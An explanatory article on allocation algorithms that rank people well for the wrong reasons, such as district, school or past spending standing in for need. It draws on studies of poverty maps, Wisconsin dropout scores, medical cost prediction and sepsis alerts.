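# Automated allocation by proxy: right results for the wrong reasons

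## What it means to allocate correctly for the wrong reason

An allocation system is software that scores or ranks people, households or places to decide who receives something scarce. Employment offices use such software to find jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment, and lenders use it to choose borrowers. It also helps staff in schools, hospitals and aid programmes direct tutoring, treatment and cash. Evaluators usually judge such a system by its results, measuring how well its ranking agrees with a record of who turned out to be in need.

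A system may give most places to the right people because it detects signs of need in each person's own circumstances. It may also do so by detecting something that is merely correlated with need in the data at hand, such as a postcode or a first name. Those people then get places for a reason that has little to do with why they should have them. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether this matters so long as the results are good.

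### From need to a place on the list

The chain that leads to a decision starts with the intended quantity, which is what the allocation is supposed to follow, such as medical need, poverty or the likelihood of repaying a loan. Often nobody can observe it directly. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of pre-trial release tools. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but the records show only arrests, so designers train the tool on re-arrest. Re-arrest is then the target, the recorded measure used to train or check a system (called the label in training data). In health care, past medical cost has been used as a target in place of medical need.

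The inputs are the facts the system has about each person. A proxy attribute is an input that correlates with the target but is not what the target measures, such as a postcode in a system that predicts illness. The system computes a score from each applicant's inputs and ranks the applicants by score. The number of places available determines the cut-off.

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, write this chain down formally and apply it to records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Each person has features x and a welfare outcome Y, and a predictor f(x) estimates the outcome from the features. The office has the capacity to screen a fraction α of the population, so it takes everyone whose predicted outcome falls below the threshold t(α). The people it wants to reach are the fraction β whose actual outcomes fall below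 t(β). The value of the system is the share of those people whom it reaches:

V = Pr[ f(x) ≤ t(α) | Y ≤ t(β) ]

This is a sensible measure for an office that wants to reach the worst-off, but the features affect it only by determining who is selected. Two predictors that select the same people therefore have the same value, whatever features each relied on.

A second common measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person in need ranks above a randomly chosen person not in need. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, compute it by comparing every person in need with every person not in need, giving each pair 1 if the order is right, ½ if they tie and 0 if the order is wrong, and averaging the results. A score unrelated to the target has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect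 score has an AUC of 1. An AUC below 0.5 means that people in need tend to rank below people not in need. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order does not affect it. For this reason Gneiting and Walz treat it as a measure of potential predictive ability, and hold that other methods are needed to judge a score's actual value in a given application.

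### Two districts

Suppose an aid agency has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from a northern district and 100 from a southern one. 90 of the northern applicants and 10 of the southern applicants are in need. The agency scores applicants only by district and gives northerners the higher score. All 100 places therefore go to northerners, 90 of whom are in need. A lottery among all 200 applicants would give an average of 50 places to people in need.

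There are 100 people in need and 100 not in need, which makes 10,000 pairs:

- 90 northerners in need against 90 southerners not in need: 8,100 pairs, all in the right order, worth 8,100.
- 90 northerners in need against 10 northerners not in need: 900 ties, worth 450.
- 10 southerners in need against 90 southerners not in need: 900 ties, worth 450.
- 10 southerners in need against 10 northerners not in need: 100 pairs, all in the wrong order, worth nothing.

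The sum is 9,000, and the AUC is 0.90. But within either district, every applicant has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50. If the northern office had only 50 places for its own 100 applicants, the score would not help it choose among them.

This calculation is an instance of a general identity. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) shows that an overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs within and across groups. The weights depend on how the people in need and the people not in need are distributed among the groups. Here, comparing northerners in need with southerners not in need contributes 0.81 of the 0.90, and half-credit for ties contributes the other 0.09.

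Which of these figures matters depends on where the decision is made. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) argue that when doctors choose whom to treat in one hospital, the within-hospital figure is the relevant one. Their model predicted death after traumatic brain injury from the patient's age, motor response and pupil reactions. Across 2,081 patients in 35 European centres, its overall concordance (a measure that works like the AUC) was 0.80, and the average within a centre was 0.77. Nearly all of the model's ability to tell patients apart therefore remains within a single hospital, unlike in the two districts, where none does.

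A factory then reopens in the north and another closes in the south, leaving 10 northern applicants and 90 southern ones in need. The unchanged score still puts the north first, so only 10 of the 100 places reach people in need. Of the 10,000 pairs, 100 are in the right order, 1,800 are ties and 8,100 are in the wrong order, which gives an AUC of 0.10.

If two districts are the same size, and a share p of the north and 1 − p of the south are in need, the overall AUC is p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. It can therefore reach 0.99 while the AUC within each district stays at 0.50. Only a perfect score rules this out. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in clinical data, points out that an overall AUC of 1 requires an AUC of 1 within every group.

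Suppose a rival score is based on caseworkers' interviews with all 200 applicants. The caseworkers judge nine in ten applicants correctly, and this rate is the same in both districts and for people in need and not in need. They flag 82 people in the north, of whom 81 are in need, and 18 in the south, of whom 9 are in need, which exactly fills the 100 places.

| | Score from the district | Score from the interview |
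|---|---|---|
| AUC overall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Places that reach people in need | 90 | 90 |
| AUC within each district | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AUC after need moves | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Places that reach people in need after the move | 10 | 90 |

An agency that looked only at the top two rows would have no reason to prefer the interviews, and might well drop them because they cost money.

### Two senses of "wrong reason"

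People who object that a system is right for the wrong reason may mean that the attribute it used is irrelevant as evidence because it carries no information about the person's own need. They may instead mean that the attribute is impermissible and should not count even if it predicts need.

The entry *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an irrelevant attribute. A bank's training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted, and the system learns that the name predicts default. Coston and colleagues call this kind of fault attribute misalignment. They argue that including an attribute with no plausible causal path to the target undermines the model's validity, meaning the degree to which the model reflects what its designer intends to measure. They allow the path to be indirect. Race is an established risk factor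 for death from COVID-19, plausibly because it affects access to health care, and that link is enough to make it informative.

The district in the example is a less clear-cut case than the name. A northern address raises the probability that an applicant is in need from 50 to 90 per cent, so it is statistical evidence of need. But it is evidence about the applicant's surroundings. It cannot distinguish an applicant from a neighbour, and it would not change if the applicant found work. Among applicants from the same district, the score is unrelated to who is in need, and in that sense it is irrelevant to the person's own case. People have long disputed whether a fact about a group can ever be a fair basis for a decision about one member.

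Whether a decision-maker may use an attribute doesn't depend on how well it predicts the outcome. The law in most contexts forbids the use of race and sex, even though they often predict loan repayment or success in a job. Attributes that the law restricts in this way are called protected attributes. The objection can extend to inputs that look neutral. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives the example of the length of a borrower's credit history, which could help a lender predict repayment but could also serve as a proxy for age, a prohibited basis for lending decisions in the United States.

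So a proxy can be wrong in one sense and not in the other. Credit history bears on how a person handles debt, but using it may still be forbidden. If the name Jamila tracks neither race nor any other protected attribute, it is worthless as evidence, but no rule forbids using it. According to the *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman hold that such arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself, and becomes one only when every lender relies on the same quirk and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. Some attributes are wrong in both senses. The entry describes hiring software that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges. If the colleges' teaching has nothing to do with the result, and the attribute is predictive only because it tracks sex, then it is no evidence of a candidate's skill and it also introduces a forbidden ground. As Sharma describes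 it, the US Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy covers this pattern, in which an attribute predicts only through group membership.

The two faults also call for different remedies. A larger training sample would remove the Jamila coincidence, but it would not make sex a permissible ground for hiring. It would only give a more precise estimate of how well sex predicts. Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe the people they judge duties of consideration that are both epistemic and practical. The epistemic sense fits the first fault and the practical sense fits the second. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) similarly distinguishes outcomes that are impermissible as targets for ethical reasons from those that are impermissible for functional ones. A score with discriminant validity does not capture either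 kind in place of the intended quantity.

### Ordinary errors and legitimate proxies

An ordinary error shows in the results. If the agency had started using the district score after need had moved, the first check would have exposed the problem with an AUC of 0.10. A score that matches need for the wrong reason passes that check. It makes individual mistakes, but so does any imperfect score. Before the move, the district score and the interviews each give 10 places to people who do not need them and miss 10 people who do. The interviews miss nine needy people in the north and one in the south, while the district score misses every needy person in the south.

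Not every proxy is suspect. Allocation would be impossible without proxies, because the intended quantity often cannot be observed. A law school cannot observe an applicant's aptitude for law before the course begins, so it relies partly on an admissions test. Hinsch similarly argues in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that employers have a legitimate interest in how candidates will perform, and can reasonably consider observable features that statistically support an estimate of future productivity. Custom also affects which proxies people accept. Sharma notes that lenders treat credit scores as acceptable even though the scores differ clearly between demographic groups.

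A proxy is legitimate as evidence if its link to the intended quantity is understood and stable, even if the proxy is coarse. Aid programmes often deliberately choose recipients by area. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) analyse the policy of giving to everyone in the worst-off unit without distinguishing among its members, and observe that membership is a useful proxy for welfare exactly when inequality between units is high. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) describes eviction-prevention outreach in which canvassers approach all residents of an area, whether or not their housing is at risk. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (2026) reports that very rough estimates of how much each unit would benefit can still produce a nearly optimal allocation.

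The same attribute can therefore be a legitimate proxy in one office and a match for the wrong reason in another. An official who sends aid north because the factory there has closed knows to reconsider when it reopens, whereas an official who has only a score and an AUC of 0.90 doesn't know which changes should prompt a different choice. Three questions remain about any system with good figures: how the match arises, how someone who sees only the figures could find it, and whether it is acceptable to use it to allocate scarce goods.

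## When place or group membership produces the match

People's needs differ in two ways. Groups have different averages, and members of the same group differ from one another. A score can agree well with its target by capturing only the differences between groups, and the law of total variance shows how well. For a target Y and a group G, such as a district or a school,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | G]) + E[Var(Y | G)]

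E[Y | G] is the average of the target in a person's group, so the first term on the right is the variance between groups and the second is the average variance within them.

Suppose a score s gives every person the average of their group. Individual departures from the average cancel out within each group, so the covariance of s with Y is simply the variance of s. The squared correlation is then

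Corr(s, Y)² = Var(s)² / (Var(s) × Var(Y)) = Var(s) / Var(Y)

which is the between-group share of the target's variance. Within a group the score is constant, so it has no covariance with the target there and its correlation counts as zero. (Strictly the correlation is undefined, because a constant has no variance to divide by.) In the two-district example, 64 per cent of the variance in need lies between the districts, which gives the district score a correlation of 0.8 with need.

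Most real scores carry some information of both kinds. Their covariance with the target splits in the same way:

Cov(s, Y) = Cov(E[s | G], E[Y | G]) + E[Cov(s, Y | G)]

As with the overall AUC, an evaluator cannot tell from the total how much comes from each term. The split also depends on how finely the evaluator divides people into groups. Dividing districts into streets can only move variance from the within-group term to the between-group term, and if each person were a separate group, all the variance would be between groups.

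### Poverty maps from satellite images

Many governments lack recent surveys of who is poor. Researchers fill the gap by training a model on satellite images of places where surveyors have measured wealth, then using it to map predicted wealth everywhere else. Social assistance programmes in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi have used such maps to choose which areas to cover.

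Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested the method in ten countries. They measured wealth in seven of them using household surveys that record what families own, in Mexico using a similar index they built from twelve household assets, in India using estimated consumption, and in the United States using household income. The regions ranged from single villages to whole municipalities. In each country they trained a model on three-quarters of the regions and predicted the wealth of the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits.

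Agreement was measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was between 0.71 and 0.83 across each country as a whole, between 0.51 and 0.74 among urban regions alone, and between 0.40 and 0.82 among rural regions alone. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural figures was more than 0.09 below the national one.

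Wealth usually varies less among rural regions than across a whole country, so even a score with equally large errors everywhere would correlate less well with wealth among rural regions alone. The lower correlation therefore does not by itself show that the maps mainly detect towns. In a more informative test from the same study, Aiken and colleagues trained a model on the images to predict only whether a region was urban, then checked how well that prediction ranked regions by wealth.

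| Rank correlation with surveyed wealth | Prediction of wealth | Prediction of being urban |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Indonesia | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Peru | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Philippines | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Nigeria | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Colombia | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Kenya | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mexico | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| United States | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| India | 0.74 | 0.26 |

In Honduras, a model trained to predict whether an area was urban ranked regions by wealth almost as well as the model trained on wealth. In India and the United States, the urban prediction ranked regions poorly, so most of the wealth model's agreement with measured wealth there must come from something else in the images. The national figures for Honduras and India are close and don't show this difference.

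Aiken and colleagues then simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of regions. Nationwide, targeting with the maps reached between 54 and 71 per cent of those regions, depending on the country, compared with 20 per cent for a random draw. The range was 46 to 65 per cent for a programme confined to urban regions and 38 to 73 per cent for one confined to rural regions. Such programmes are fairly common, so an agency could easily adopt a map based on a national figure that does not apply to its own decision.

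The nationwide programme also divided aid wrongly between town and country. In eight countries, rural regions received about 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than the survey data would have given them, because the predictions were pulled towards the average, which made poor villages look less poor than they were. In the Philippines and the United States, rural regions received 2 to 3 points too much. The more important error there seems to have been the reliance on built-up land, which hid poor urban areas.

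Setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural regions corrected the division when the official classification of each region was known, but did not help when the classification had to come from the satellite images. Separate cut-offs also leave the order of regions within each group unchanged, so they would not help an agency that works only in cities.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system estimated public middle-school students' probability of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student and the school. It labeled students with a low probability "high risk". *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the results for about 215,000 eighth-graders, usually aged 13 or 14.

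The scores ranked students well. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high risk, and the AUC was 0.80. They were less reliable for comparing White and non-White students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have put White students ahead of non-White students at the same risk.

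To find out where the accuracy came from, Perdomo and colleagues trained two new models. One used only school and district data, such as cohort size, average test scores and local income. The other added each student's record, including attendance, grades in state tests, discipline, race and family income. Adding the student records raised the AUC by 0.082, or 10.2 per cent, which implies an AUC of about 0.80 for the first model. The state's system also had an AUC of about 0.80, but the figures come from different tests, and the new models used census data that the state's system did not.

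Wisconsin's segregation explains much of this. Rich and poor families live in different districts, so students who share a school tend to resemble one another. Even the model with access to every individual fact gave most students in a school nearly the same prediction. Five high schools out of more than 500 produced 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Most other schools differ little, and graduation rates at the 35th and 85th percentiles are only about five percentage points apart.

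Perdomo and colleagues concluded that the state could have directed help by school just as effectively. Of the 11 per cent of students whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of the 11 per cent chosen using facts about their schools and districts. Suppose that help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any student whose chance is below 95 per cent. Both groups are far below that, so helping 1,000 students from either group would produce about 50 more graduates.

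The conclusion depends on everyone in that range benefiting equally from help. For German jobseekers, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo measured the share of the worst-off whom a system reaches. The full model is clearly better by that measure. Of every 100 students it selects, 39 would fail to graduate on time, compared with 32 of every 100 selected by school, so it reaches about a fifth more such students. If tutoring helped only students who would otherwise fail, the full model would also produce about a fifth more graduates. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that the opposite is more likely, because the students selected by school had better attendance and test scores and so were closer to graduating.

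It is uncertain whether the labels helped anyone. Students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label were almost identical, so a difference in their later graduation rates can be attributed to the label. In a study published at a computing conference in June 2025, Perdomo and colleagues estimated a gain of about 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12, so there may have been no benefit. The education department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe what schools should do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

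School counsellors, the main users of the scores, used them to decide which of their new ninth-graders needed attention. A school's characteristics cannot help with that choice because they are the same for every student there, and a counsellor can tell little from the statewide AUC of 0.80 about how well the score would work within one school. Those characteristics are much more useful to a state official choosing between schools. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a technology news outlet, that predictions from school or district data would offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

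### When individual prediction is worth its price

The Wisconsin result led to the more general question of when an office gains by ranking people rather than places. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) answered it with a mathematical model in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. In the model, an office can either pay for predictions about every individual and spend the rest of its budget on the people with the lowest predicted welfare, or skip the predictions and spend the whole budget in the worst-off units, such as schools or neighbourhoods. Ranking people avoids spending money on those who are already well off, but it leaves less money for help.

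In the simplest version of the model, the office helps everyone in the units it chooses, and the units are evenly spaced from worst to best. Let r be the average share of people in a unit who are too well off to benefit fully. Let g, between 0 and 1, measure how unequal the units are, and let C be the cost of helping the entire population. Choosing by unit is then certain to do at least as well as choosing by individual if

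p / B ≥ r × [1 − g × (1 − B / C)]

With r = 0.4 and a budget that could help a tenth of the population, choosing by unit is at least as good as prediction once predictions cost 11 per cent of the budget, if the units are very unequal (g = 0.8). If they are fairly equal (g = 0.2), the threshold is 33 per cent. Below the threshold, either method may do better. A larger budget also favours prediction, because the office soon runs out of very poor units. With g = 0.8 and enough money to help half the population, the threshold rises from 11 to 24 per cent.

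This comparison favours prediction because it assumes that the predictions are perfect once the office has paid for them. Other versions of the model favour choosing by unit, because they assume that local staff can recognise the best-off people and leave most of them out. Shirali and colleagues applied one such version to family incomes in American school districts, assuming that staff skip the top 30 per cent and that prediction takes 20 per cent of the budget. Choosing by district did better in greater Los Angeles and New York State, where districts are very unequal, while choosing by individual did better in Utah, where districts are less unequal.

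Unlike teachers, who may well know which of their students need no help, canvassers who go door to door offering advice about eviction do not know which tenants are safe. *Who Pays the RENT?* compares two ways of spending the same canvassing budget in St. Louis, one of the most segregated cities in the United States. Canvassers could visit every property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent evictions, or only the properties that a model had flagged as high risk. Moving to another neighbourhood cost between 3 and 50 times as much as moving to another property in the same one.

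In almost every comparison, targeting individual properties found more of those where evictions followed than visiting every door in whole neighbourhoods did. The exception was in the suburban county, when the budget was small, the travel cost was at its highest and canvassers had to visit the riskiest properties first. In one simulation for the county, the budget was enough to cover three whole neighbourhoods and each visit cut the chance of eviction by 30 per cent. Targeting prevented an expected 67 evictions, against 12 for visiting every door.

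This is consistent with the earlier model, because the costs are different. The eviction study counts the cost of travel and visits but treats the predictions as free, and canvassers can skip safe households only by using the predictions. A second difference is that segregation by race and income concentrated the risk of eviction less than one might expect. The eviction model flagged only about 7 per cent of properties in the city and 11 per cent in the county, and these were spread over many neighbourhoods.

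The variance formula shows why a rare outcome favours individual prediction. Suppose the yearly eviction rate is 2 per cent in half of a city's neighbourhoods and 0.5 per cent in the other half. The first half has four times the risk, yet less than half of one per cent of the variance in eviction lies between the two halves. A score based only on neighbourhood would have a useful-looking AUC of 0.65, but a canvasser who visited every household in the higher-risk half would waste 98 of every 100 visits on households that would not face eviction.

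The price of prediction varies just as much between programmes. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation*, compare spending on prediction with spending on more places, using data from Ethiopia and Germany. In Ethiopia, an aid programme would have to spend about $13 per household on interviews to estimate how poor each one is, before giving selected households $100 a year. An agency that interviewed 100 households and paid 20 would spend 39 per cent of its budget on interviews, and one that paid only 5 would spend 72 per cent. In the study's simulations, programmes with annual budgets below about $1.5 billion did best by interviewing only some households, while larger ones did best by interviewing them all.

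The German employment agency already holds detailed records on jobseekers, so a basic prediction costs it little. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 jobseekers, it can help 100 and wants to reach the 150 who will be unemployed longest. Choosing at random would reach 15 of those 150, using the model would reach 42, and a perfect prediction would reach 100. Accurate targeting becomes less valuable here as the number of places grows, whereas in Ethiopia larger budgets justified more spending on data. The Ethiopian programme has to pay for interviews, and a larger programme can spread that cost over more recipients. Once the information is free, accuracy matters most when there are few places.

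Better prediction is also more valuable when help can do harm. A training course may delay someone who would soon have found work anyway. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues counted this harm in the German data, they found that adding training places could leave jobseekers worse off overall, while better predictions became more valuable. The same harm is a reason against training everyone in a district with high unemployment, though the study did not test that policy.

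Two other results from 2026 suggest that individual predictions need not be as expensive, or as wasteful, as the earlier comparisons assumed. *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* explains why rough estimates can be enough. An office choosing among M units needs to know only whether each unit's benefit is above or below the cut-off, and mistakes close to the cut-off reduce the total benefit only slightly. Estimating every benefit to within ε takes on the order of M/ε² observations, while getting within a fraction ε of the best possible allocation takes on the order of M/ε, provided the benefits are spread smoothly around the cut-off. With ε at 0.05, the allocation needs roughly a twentieth as much data as the full set of estimates.

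Basic models that predict a household's consumption from its housing, education and possessions miss about 72 per cent of the poor on average in nine African countries. Programmes usually treat these predictions as exact and give the most money to the households that look poorest, some of which are the households with the largest errors. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) proposes a rule that accounts for the uncertainty in each prediction. In simulations, this rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people with the same budget and the same predictions. When individual targeting performs poorly, the reason may therefore be partly the rule that turns predictions into payments.

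### If the place causes the need

A defender of allocation by place can object that it may involve no mistake. A school with too few teachers may cause its students to drop out, and a district without jobs may keep its residents poor. A score based on the school or district would then reflect the actual cause of the need. As the previous section described, Coston and colleagues consider an attribute relevant even if its causal path is indirect. Perdomo and colleagues likewise think their results support a common view among education researchers, that social and economic structures explain dropout more than individual students do.

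The objection holds if the causal claim is true, but accurate prediction doesn't show that it is. Families with little money may live in a district because its housing is cheap, and their children might be just as likely to drop out of any other school. School-level facts would predict dropout equally well whether or not the school contributed to it. Evidence about students who changed schools, or about schools whose funding changed, could distinguish these explanations. The Wisconsin study measured the effect of a risk label, not the effect of attending one school instead of another.

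How much this matters depends on the kind of help. If a state wants to send tutors to places where many students are at risk, it needs to know only where those students are, whichever explanation is correct. Smaller classes and better buildings, however, reduce dropout only if conditions at the school contribute to it. Perdomo and colleagues count such measures as an advantage of targeting by school, since a state cannot give them to one student at a time.

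Even when place or group membership does cause need, it does not help with a choice among people who share it, such as the new students a school counsellor has to rank. Allocation by place also misses people whose need has a different cause. In the Wisconsin test data, 10 per cent of students had less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating on time, according to the full model, but were not in the high-risk group chosen by school. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them.

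## When the target is itself a stand-in

So far, this report has treated the target as the standard of correctness, using surveyed wealth for the poverty maps and on-time graduation for the dropout scores. But a target is also a measurement, and it can have the same fault as the score checked against it.

Suppose a clinic spends $1,000 a year per unit of need on patients who live nearby, and $700 on patients who live far away and miss appointments. A distant patient with 8 units of need costs $5,600, and a nearby patient with 6 units costs $6,000. If the clinic uses spending as its target, a perfect prediction ranks the nearby patient first, although the distant patient is sicker. A score that measured need perfectly would rank the distant patient first, but the clinic would count that as an error when it checked the score against spending, and would reject the better score.

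An evaluator can discover this only by using another measure of need, as tests of construct validity do. The cases below all come from health care, where hospitals often record illness, treatment and timing as well as the target.

### Medical spending as a measure of need

Many American hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to invite. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital.

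The product uses one year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year. The data include diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with records of what each patient later cost and how ill each one was. They could therefore test the same scores against two outcomes. A score R is calibrated across race for an outcome Y if patients with equal scores have the same average outcome whatever their race:

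E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This was roughly true for spending but false for illness. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

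The two results are compatible because Black patients received less care for the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with equal numbers of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. The likely reasons include transport, work, childcare, patients' trust in doctors, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

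The product did predict its target, since the patients it ranked highest went on to cost the most. It relied on records of past care, and patients who struggle to get care have thinner records and lower future bills without being any healthier. A standard accuracy check compares predicted with actual spending, so it would have shown little error, even if run separately for each race. Removing race from the inputs could not have helped, because race was never among them.

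To test how much depended on the target, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, keeping the inputs and method the same and changing only the target. They looked at the top 3 per cent of patients in the remaining third. Avoidable spending here means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target used in training | Share of all spending in the top group | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
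|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that judged these models by how well they predict total spending would choose the first. The Society of Actuaries used this measure to compare the ten most widely used products, including this one. The model trained on illness scores worst of the three on this measure, although its top group has 41 per cent more of the chronic conditions and nearly twice the share of Black patients.

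Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Allocation Multiplicity* that a hospital may not avoid the problem by training many models and choosing among those that are equally accurate. Biases in the available data may lead every accurate model to rate the same qualified people as poor candidates. When they sampled equally accurate models for a healthcare allocation, the models missed many selections that would have been just as useful and less discriminatory.

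The summary of the 2019 study gives a larger rise in the share of Black patients, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. Starting from the product's own scores, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation uses each patient's actual number of conditions, which no hospital knows in advance, and it never replaces a Black patient with a White one. The rise from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a hospital could gain by changing the target.

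Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, the share would have been 26.9 per cent.

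The programmes exist partly to save money, and if that is the goal, it is sensible to predict a patient's future cost, as the manufacturer did. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable spending would then be the better target even for a hospital interested only in its budget. Both sides assume that the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from the programme, which the study did not test.

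The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

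Patient outcomes can understate the needs of people who got a great deal of care, just as spending understates the needs of people who get too little. The standard example is a pneumonia risk model that Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed in 2015. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues retell the case in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The model predicted that pneumonia patients who also had asthma were less likely than others to develop complications. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Researchers noticed the problem before any hospital used the model.

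An accuracy check would not have revealed this, as some invented figures show. Suppose that with ordinary treatment, 20 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma and 10 per cent of other patients would have complications. Intensive care reduces the figure for asthmatic patients to 5 per cent, so the hospital's records contain a complication rate of 5 per cent for patients with asthma and 10 per cent for everyone else. A model that learns these rates will be accurate for new patients as long as the hospital keeps sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. If the hospital instead uses the model to decide who goes there, asthmatic patients no longer get intensive care and their complication rate rises to 20 per cent.

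Y(1) is a patient's outcome with intensive care, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. To decide who needs a bed, a hospital has to know Y(0) for everyone. Its records contain Y(1) for the asthmatic patients and Y(0) for most of the others, in a single column labelled "outcome". Asthma helped the model predict that column because it indicated which treatment a patient had received.

Coston and colleagues describe the same fault in child protection. Call workers decide which reports of suspected abuse an agency should investigate, and an investigation can lead to services that make a child safer. If designers train a model on what later happened to children without accounting for those services, it will recommend against investigating families who would probably benefit from them. Designers can correct for past decisions when the records include everything that influenced both the decision and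 the outcome. If some of those influences are missing, designers can still estimate a range for the risk.

In the asthma case, even complete records might not be enough. If every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the hospital would have no examples of how such patients fare without it. Designers would have to get that information from doctors, other hospitals or an experiment.

### Sepsis scores and clinicians' orders

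The pneumonia model erred because treatment changed the outcome. Treatment records can also reveal the outcome when they are among a model's inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics for a suspected infection has already made a prediction, and a model can copy it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Patients do better when treated early, so a warning is valuable if it comes before staff notice the problem. Epic, which supplies hospitals with electronic health records, developed one of the most widely used warning models. Every 20 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100 based on their record, including any antibiotics.

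Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9 per cent. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff time, then measured how well these scores separated the stays with sepsis from the rest. They did this for three cutoffs, each earlier than the last. They also counted alerts, which the hospital issued at a score of 6 or more.

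| Scores counted | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign that staff had begun to act | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

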